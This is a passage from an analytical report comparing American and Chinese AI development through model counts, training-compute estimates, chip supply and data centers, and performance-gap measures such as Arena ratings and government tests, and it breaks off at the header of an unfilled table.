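| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
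| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 95 | |

These totals come from charts of how developers released their models, and Stanford HAI notes that they may differ slightly from totals elsewhere in its reports. Even so, the totals for the most recent years went up, and the 2024 total went up by more than half.

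The 2026 edition does not give revised national totals for 2024. But if both countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, the United States must have released at least 51 in 2024 and China at least 31. The 2025 edition therefore left out at least 11 American models, about a fifth of the total, and at least 16 Chinese models, more than half. Measured consistently, China's output went from at least 31 to 30. It appeared to double because the earlier count was less complete.

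This also suggests that first counts underestimate China more than they underestimate the United States, which would happen if Epoch finds Chinese models more slowly. But the evidence covers only one year, and a change in how staff applied the criteria could have contributed.

Something similar had happened a year earlier. Fudan University compares 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023 with 40 and 15 for 2024, which makes China's output look flat. The two pairs of figures come from different editions of Stanford HAI's report. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported that China released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, so its 2023 total for China must by then have been higher than 15.

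The 2025 edition offered explanations for the fall in 2024, such as larger training runs and the difficulty of developing new approaches. At the time, the worldwide total seemed to have dropped by 42%, from 105 to 61. The revised figures show a drop of 18%, from 119 to 98, so more than half of the apparent decline came from models that were not yet in the data.

The totals for 2016 to 2020 fell, so Epoch cannot have only added models. Some older models must have lost their notable status or left the data for other reasons. Google's total for 2014 to 2024 also fell, from 186 notable models in the 2025 edition to 179 in the 2026 edition, so at least seven Google models were dropped. The 2026 edition lists 191 Google models for 2014 to 2025, of which 12 are from 2025.

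The higher citation threshold is a likely reason. A 2018 model with 2,000 citations would have been notable under the old rule but would have to qualify some other way under the new one. Recent models depend less on citations to qualify because they have had little time to collect any, so the change would mainly reduce the totals for older years. Neither Epoch nor Stanford HAI confirms this explanation.

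Taking every year from a single edition avoids mixing old and new rules, but the latest year is always the least complete. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from February 12, 2026, six weeks after the end of 2025. The previous edition used a copy from March 17, which gave Epoch a month longer to find the latest year's models. The worldwide count fell by three models in 2025, from 98 to 95. If Epoch has since added four models from 2025 without changing the total for 2024, the decline has become an increase.

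A fairer comparison would apply the same criteria to copies of the database saved the same length of time after each year ended. Epoch updates the downloadable version daily, so researchers who keep old copies could do this. Until someone does, the count of 30 Chinese models for 2025 is best treated as a minimum, and it will probably rise in the 2027 edition.

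## How do policymakers use the counts, and what can a count show?

Officials and state media in both countries tend to quote counts that rank their own country first and treat them as evidence of overall strength in AI. They often leave out the warnings that came with the data. Counts are better suited to narrower questions, such as how many organizations build leading models, how many services a regulator has to check, and how much of a country's output comes from one company.

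### Chinese ministries and state media

In July 2024, CAICT put China's share of the world's large models at 36%. *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the figure as a sign of a booming industry but acknowledges that the United States had a larger share.

A year later, the conference total of 1,509 models put China first, and some of the claims became broader. China Daily ran a headline that China "tops global AI development", which turns a lead in the number of models into a lead in AI as a whole. A Xinhua story that the Hunan provincial government republished on its website claims only that China has the most models. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, likewise reports that China leads the world in released large models. The total reached the press without a warning or even a definition of a large model.

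In 2026, senior officials pointed more to how much people use Chinese AI. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference that the sector had seen "explosive growth", and gave as evidence that Chinese language models were processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day by the end of May (Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"*, 2026). In July, the chief engineer of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cited more than 10 billion downloads of open models (CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power*, 2026). In December, another ministry official gave the number of AI companies and the industry's size, 1.2 trillion yuan or about $179 billion (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026).

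This emphasis fits the government's policy of widespread adoption, though three public appearances are weak evidence of a deliberate change. The ministry also still counts products, and says Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid robots, over half of the world total.

Chinese cities also use model counts to compete with each other. In January 2026, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced that the city had more than 200 registered large models, 30% of the national total. The figure comes from the national register, so it counts filed services rather than separate models.

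### The White House and Congress

In January 2026 the president's Council of Economic Advisers published a paper on AI and growth, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). In April the White House published a version of it, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. Both report that the United States had 154 of the world's 331 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3" in 2024. They present the figures under the heading "Performance", as evidence that America leads.

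The numbers come from Epoch's list of large-scale models, by way of Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025). The comparison with GPT-3 is misleading because 10^23 FLOP is the list's minimum, and some models on it used thousands of times more compute. The 154 systems are also a running total over several years, which is clear from the chart's title but not from the text.

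Our World in Data gives several warnings about the list:

- The compute threshold corresponds to a training cost of only hundreds of thousands of dollars. The White House puts the cost of Grok 4 at about $490 million.
- One model can add to the totals of several countries.
- Epoch may have missed proprietary and secret models.
- The data for 2025 are incomplete.

The White House chapter includes only part of this. A note under its chart gives the compute threshold but leaves out the double counting and the missing models. The text avoids the incomplete year, 2025, by using 2024 data, but the chart includes 2025 without a warning. The chapter does warn that a different dataset, on computing clusters, covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

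The chapter's full paragraph gives a fairer picture than the count in its first sentence. Right after giving the count, the White House says that the gap between each country's best models is relatively small. It also quotes a Microsoft report that found only seven countries with a model among the top 200, the last of them, Israel, 11 months behind the United States.

Congress has received both counts of models and claims about the best ones. The record of a May 2025 House hearing includes the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration. The report describes the United States as the world leader in producing frontier models.

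In the staff paper for Congress's China commission, Luong compares each country's largest models and separately cites a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models as evidence that Chinese AI is spreading. The count fits this claim better because a derivative exists only if someone chose to adapt the original, but it doesn't show how many people use the derivatives.

### How the AI Index's warning disappears

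Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the chapter that contains the national totals, warns that the AI Index is "not a census" and advises readers to treat trends as patterns within Epoch's list. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) omits this warning from the list of main findings at the front and says there that the United States "still produces more top-tier AI models". "Top-tier" is stronger than "notable", since a model can be notable because it was expensive to train or has many users.

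The stronger term, "top-tier," later appeared in Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), which says that the United States released 61 such models in 2023 and China 15, followed by 40 and 15 in 2024. It gives these counts as part of an argument that the performance gap has narrowed, then switches to the difference between the two countries' best scores on Arena, which was 2.7% in March 2026. The counts and the score gap are separate measures, so China could release fewer models and still close the gap in scores.

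The same edition of the AI Index can support opposite headlines. An American official can cite its count of 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China. In the China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise*, Cheng (2026) interprets the findings as marking "the end of a long-assumed US lead in AI".

Officials and journalists have used different counts to describe Europe's position in AI. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a thriving industry with more than 6,800 AI startups and three of the world's 11 highest-ranked supercomputers. PYMNTS, a trade news outlet, reported the plan alongside the AI Index's counts of notable models for 2024 (40 for the United States, 15 for China and 3 for Europe) and concluded that the EU was starting from well behind. Europe can have thousands of AI companies and very few notable models because most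 AI companies build products on models that someone else trained.

Europe also does well in a count of state-backed AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) lists 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and 85 in China. According to the chapter, the count is only a proxy for government-backed computing capacity, and private companies own most of the world's large AI clusters.

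### Counts inside composite indices

Some researchers combine many indicators into one score per country. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They scaled each indicator between a low and a high value chosen in advance, such as an international benchmark or a policy goal, then combined the results into seven weighted dimensions.

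| Dimension | Maximum points | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 9.98 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.03 | 8.72 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.15 | 6.91 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Li and Yin attribute the American lead in technical performance to better frontier models, citing the AI Index's count of 40 notable American models to 15 Chinese ones. They do not mention that the data are not a census or explain how much the count contributes to the score. The count is also out of date, since the revised data at least double China's total for 2024.

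The count did not determine which country came first, however. If we remove technical performance and rescale the other six dimensions to 100 points, the United States still leads by about 65 to 58. The weights matter more for the size of the lead. If we drop policy and governance and double the weight of social impact, the one dimension where China scores higher, the American lead shrinks from 8.7 points to about 2. Neither set of weights is obviously right, so the order of the two countries is more reliable than the size of the lead.

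Stanford HAI's national ranking has the same difficulty. According to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), the 2024 ranking combined 42 indicators, including journal papers, private investment and AI laws passed, with weights from a panel of experts. The United States came first, China second and the United Kingdom third. A politician who quotes a ranking like this usually doesn't know which counts went into it.

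### What a count can show

A regulator needs to know how many products it has to check, and China's regulator can get that number directly from its register. European regulators could use Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP to estimate how many models will fall under the AI Act's stricter rules.

Counts can also show how many organizations are able to build leading models. Stanford HAI's chart of the organizations with the most notable models in 2025 lists 20, including ten in mainland China and eight in the United States. China leads on this measure, although it trails in the number of models.

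The number of organizations matters for coordinating on safety. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have covered about three-quarters of America's notable models in 2025. The three most productive Chinese companies made 18 of China's 30, so a similar agreement there would have covered only 60%.

| Notable models in 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 50 | 30 |
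| Organizations on Stanford HAI's chart | 8 | 10 |
| Largest developer | OpenAI, 19 (38%) | Alibaba, 11 (37%) |
| Two largest companies together | 31 (62%) | 15 (50%) |
| Total without the largest developer | 31 | 19 |

These shares probably overstate how concentrated the industry is in both countries, because Epoch is more likely to miss a model from a little-known developer than one from OpenAI or Alibaba.

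A count can also show how open developers are. Of the 95 notable models released worldwide in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source code. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to audit models and check developers' safety claims. The finding that most notable models lack published training code would hold even if the list had a fairly large error. If Epoch had missed ten models that all published their training code, the share without it would fall from 84% to 76%.

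### How one company can move a national total

OpenAI made 19 of the 50 notable American models in 2025. Without them, the United States would have had 31 and China 30. China's count also depends heavily on one company, Alibaba. Without both companies' models, the United States would have led by 31 to 19.

OpenAI's total partly reflects how often it chooses to release models. In 2025 it launched GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 before the end of the year, along with many specialized and smaller models. Another company might have saved the same improvements for one or two big launches. If OpenAI had combined its 19 notable models into six releases, the American total would have been 37, and OpenAI's best model at the end of the year could have been just as good.

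Adding ten models weaker than a country's best raises its count without improving its best model. The two measures are somewhat related, because Epoch treats state-of-the-art performance as one reason to call a model notable. A country with no notable models is therefore very unlikely to have the best one. But among countries with dozens, the totals are a poor guide to which has the best model.

The companies with the top American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026 had each released fewer notable models in 2025 than a domestic competitor. Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model, had released 7, compared with OpenAI's 19. ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model, had released 3, compared with Alibaba's 11.

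## What do model size and computing power show?

Training compute is a better measure of the resources behind a model than its number of parameters. The leading American developers publish neither, so comparisons with China depend on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three or more. The United States as a whole clearly has more computing power than China, but analysts disagree about whether the national total matters or only the amount one developer can gather for its own training.

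### Why parameter counts mislead

Chinese developers have moved to models with more than a trillion parameters. Alibaba passed that size in September 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, called parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their leading models, so nobody can properly compare the United States and China on this measure. According to Stanford HAI, the companies also withhold how much training data they used and how long training took. The largest published sizes have stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years, which probably understates the real growth.

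Published sizes can also make China look further ahead than it is. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. But K3 is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only 16 of its 896 groups of parameters (the "experts"), according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so only 104 billion parameters are active for each token. A model that used all of its 200 billion parameters would do about twice as much arithmetic per token as K3, with one-fourteenth as many parameters.

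A model's total parameter count still affects how many facts it can store. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and compared their scores with their size. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Li then used the scores of closed models to estimate their size. The 90% range for each estimate runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, and the estimates are too low for models that refuse to answer many questions. Estimates based on a model's price and speed are also uncertain by a factor of two or more.

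A model that stores more facts isn't necessarily better at reasoning. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think, an American open model with 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several tests to Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. "Comparable" is generous, since Stanford HAI's chart for one of these tests, a high school mathematics competition, shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%. Even so, the gap is fairly small given the difference in size.

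### Estimating training compute

Researchers usually estimate the compute used to train a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens trained on

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur as the token passes through the model, and about four go to working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its methods, specifies that only the active experts count.

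DeepSeek published everything the formula needs in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high. That would put DeepSeek-V3 well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold.

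We can check the result against the hardware. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million chip-hours on the main stage of training. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations per second to reach a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 35% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch finds that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50%. Reaching 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP would have required each chip to run at six times that peak. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak, but the higher figure would still be impossible.

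The same calculation works for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its next generation.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Wrong result from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
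| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

V4-Pro is just below 10^25, but these figures cover only the first stage of training. The omission hardly matters for V3, because the later stages took only about 124,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 4%. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. That work could easily have taken V4-Pro over the threshold.

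The formula also leaves out failed attempts and experiments. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour, and noted that this excluded its earlier research. Comparing that figure with another company's whole research budget would make DeepSeek's work look far cheaper than it was.

### When developers disclose nothing

If a developer keeps a model's size and data secret, Epoch can sometimes estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of training. Otherwise it uses test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then finds the amount of compute that matches the secret model's score. Its final estimate is the median of the estimates from all the tests.

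The average error of this method is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI's results for individual models suggest that the method overestimates Chinese compute. Epoch's estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2, almost twice too high for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and slightly too high for Qwen2. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, it was about a third too low.

Three Chinese models are a small sample, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The method assumes that models with equal scores used about equal compute, so it overestimates the compute used by a developer that trains unusually efficiently. The error for Qwen2.5-72B would have put the model above 10^25 FLOP when it was below.

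Epoch also estimates computing power from executives' comments about cost. Anthropic's remarks suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and from this Epoch inferred that it used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a roughly ninefold range.

Epoch labels each compute estimate in its database by how certain it is. The 90% range extends a factor of 3 in each direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Epoch's main fallback is to estimate compute from test scores, but it doesn't do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so Epoch can no longer use this method for the models people most want to compare.

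### The largest known training runs

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. The table compares it with the largest Chinese runs with available estimates, including Luong's figure for Qwen3-Max.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 3 | United States | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
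| GLM-4-Plus | China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 1.5 × 10^25 | Luong's figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and data |

On these figures, the largest American training run used 14 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. The ratio rises to 20 if we leave out GLM-4-Plus, whose estimate comes from the method that seems to overstate Chinese compute. Kimi K3 may belong near the top of the Chinese list. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

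The American figures are probably out of date. Epoch finds that compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 a year after Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest American models of 2026. No developer has confirmed a training run that large. Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison of American and Chinese compute "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers don't report how much they use.

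A larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Other companies had put more of their compute into experiments to find better ways of training.

### Chips and data centers

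Researchers compare national computing power in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit leaves out how fast a chip can reach its memory and exchange data with other chips, and both affect training. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, published these specifications:

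| Chip | Year | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Bandwidth between chips (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3,200 | 540 |

The 910C has 76% of the H100's peak speed but only 60% of its bandwidth between chips, so it is probably a little worse for large training runs than the standard unit implies.

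Huawei's bigger problem is how few chips it can make. Each one needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power of Nvidia's output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly concludes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's.

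Counting data centers, like counting models, ignores their size. Stanford HAI, which gives this warning about its own count, lists 5,427 data centers in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures electrical capacity instead and reports 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than 2 to 1. These figures cover all data centers, including many with no AI chips. The paper also finds that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

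Satellite images allow a more careful estimate for a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment on the roofs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

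That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

State media give a different impression. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes a campus that also opened in Inner Mongolia, in August, as the world's largest single AI computing facility. But the campus's 2 gigawatts is its planned total, and its owner, Envision, bases its own claim on how many tokens the site can generate, which measures capacity for running models rather than training them.

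Horinger is still big enough to train a strong model. At 30% of peak speed, the whole site could repeat the main training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about five days. It would need eight months to train Grok 4, compared with 17 days for Colossus 2. These times assume that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's, which is optimistic.

Chinese developers seem to train mostly on foreign chips. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, is that they often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the first stage of training a large one. The food-delivery company Meituan may be an exception. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

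### Smuggled and rented chips

Official sales figures miss chips that reached China despite American export restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.9 million for all the 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. If both figures are roughly right, China has gained more computing power from smuggling than from Huawei, its leading chipmaker.

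The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

This mismatch would also occur with legal goods, and the trade category includes ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits AI servers and is far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the total of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

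Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, often legally. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that Chinese companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that they rent from Western cloud companies. Nobody outside those cloud companies knows the full amount, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, because they don't publish it. A tally by location counts a chip in Virginia as American even if a Beijing company rents it to train a Chinese model.

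### National totals or one developer's chips?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. More than half of China's would be Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. CSIS argues that this three-to-one lead is not decisive: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." China only has to give one developer enough chips to match the best American model. CSIS thinks China could already assemble the 100,000 or so that xAI used in Memphis. But by 2030 a single model might need millions, and China's total supply would then limit even a favored developer.

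RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats a country's total computing power as the more important advantage. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones on tests within the year, but argued that a larger supply of chips would still help the United States transform its economy and keep its lead in technology. Companies need computing power to serve every customer, as well as to train the model.

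CSIS is right that total computing power is a poor guide to what the best developer can do. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. xAI had the least of the five, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents to OpenAI's 1.7 million by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it carried out the largest known training run.

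But a developer needs more chips to compete than a single training run requires. OpenAI could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 11 days with the chips it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power that year to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research and development spending went to experiments rather than final training runs. A Chinese developer with just enough chips for one big run would have to choose its training methods with far less testing.

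Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, about 20 times what training Grok 4 took. They doubted that this capacity would produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips and used many of them to serve customers.

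This may be changing. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's completed data center capacity. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would give a single developer more chips than Horinger now has running.

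## How far behind the best American models are the best Chinese ones?

On broad collections of tests, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American ones in early December 2026. The lag was closer to six months in cybersecurity, and US government tests earlier in the year found an overall lag of six to eight months. Which estimate people believe matters because developers who think a rival is close may cut back on testing. The figure people quote most often is a percentage, not a number of months.

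### Where the 2.7% figure comes from

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, where visitors vote between pairs of anonymous answers. Arena uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess players are rated. Stanford HAI used Arena's style-adjusted ratings, which make it harder for a model to climb just by writing longer answers with more formatting.

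Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, and 39 divided by 1,464 is 2.7%. The arithmetic is right, but the percentage has no clear meaning, because only the difference between two ratings predicts how people will vote. On this kind of scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a lead of 39 points, the leader's expected share of the votes is:

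1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Leaving ties aside, people would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464. People would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the gap would be 8.4%. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the gap would be 1.6%.

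The expected share of votes doesn't have this problem, so it is a better way to compare gaps from different years:

| Leader and runner-up on Arena | Date | Gap in points | Gap as reported | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B (best closed and open) | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (best American and Chinese) | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
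| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (best closed and open) | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (best American and Chinese) | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

A 56% preference is a small lead, but calling the gap "closed" is a little too strong. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI each had a model rated above ByteDance's. Many questions people ask on Arena are probably also too easy to show which of two strong models is better. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several versions of a model on the site before publishing one, and that training on Arena data improves results on Arena-style tests.

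Other percentages are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By that measure, China was much further behind in the spring than the AI Index's 2.7% implies.

### How to measure a lag in months

To calculate a lag, a researcher takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two models. Raschka did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026.

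The result still depends on which date we use for the Chinese model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could first use K3.1 Pro on October 23, which gives a lag of 52 days. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, which gives 64 days. Raschka's figure of 93 days runs to December 3, the day of the calculation. A lag counted up to the present grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model.

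All three figures show how long ago American developers had a public model as good as K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers could need more or less time than that to match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Lags and ratings can also give very different impressions of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's method when it came out in January 2025, but a few weeks later it was only five points behind on Arena.

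Another approach is to fit a trend line through each country's best scores and measure how far apart in time the lines are. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because it treats both countries alike and can show whether the gap is growing. But the answer depends on the kind of line one fits, and a trend line can hide a sudden jump by either country.

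Converting points into months also depends on how fast the leaders were improving. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, or four months. Epoch compares this 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model that spring, is 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap.

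### Tests by the American and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the best public American models.

CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

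DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. As on Arena, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds, but here the odds are those of solving a task. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The average conceals large differences between tests:

| Test | What it measures | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
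|---|---|---|---|---|---|
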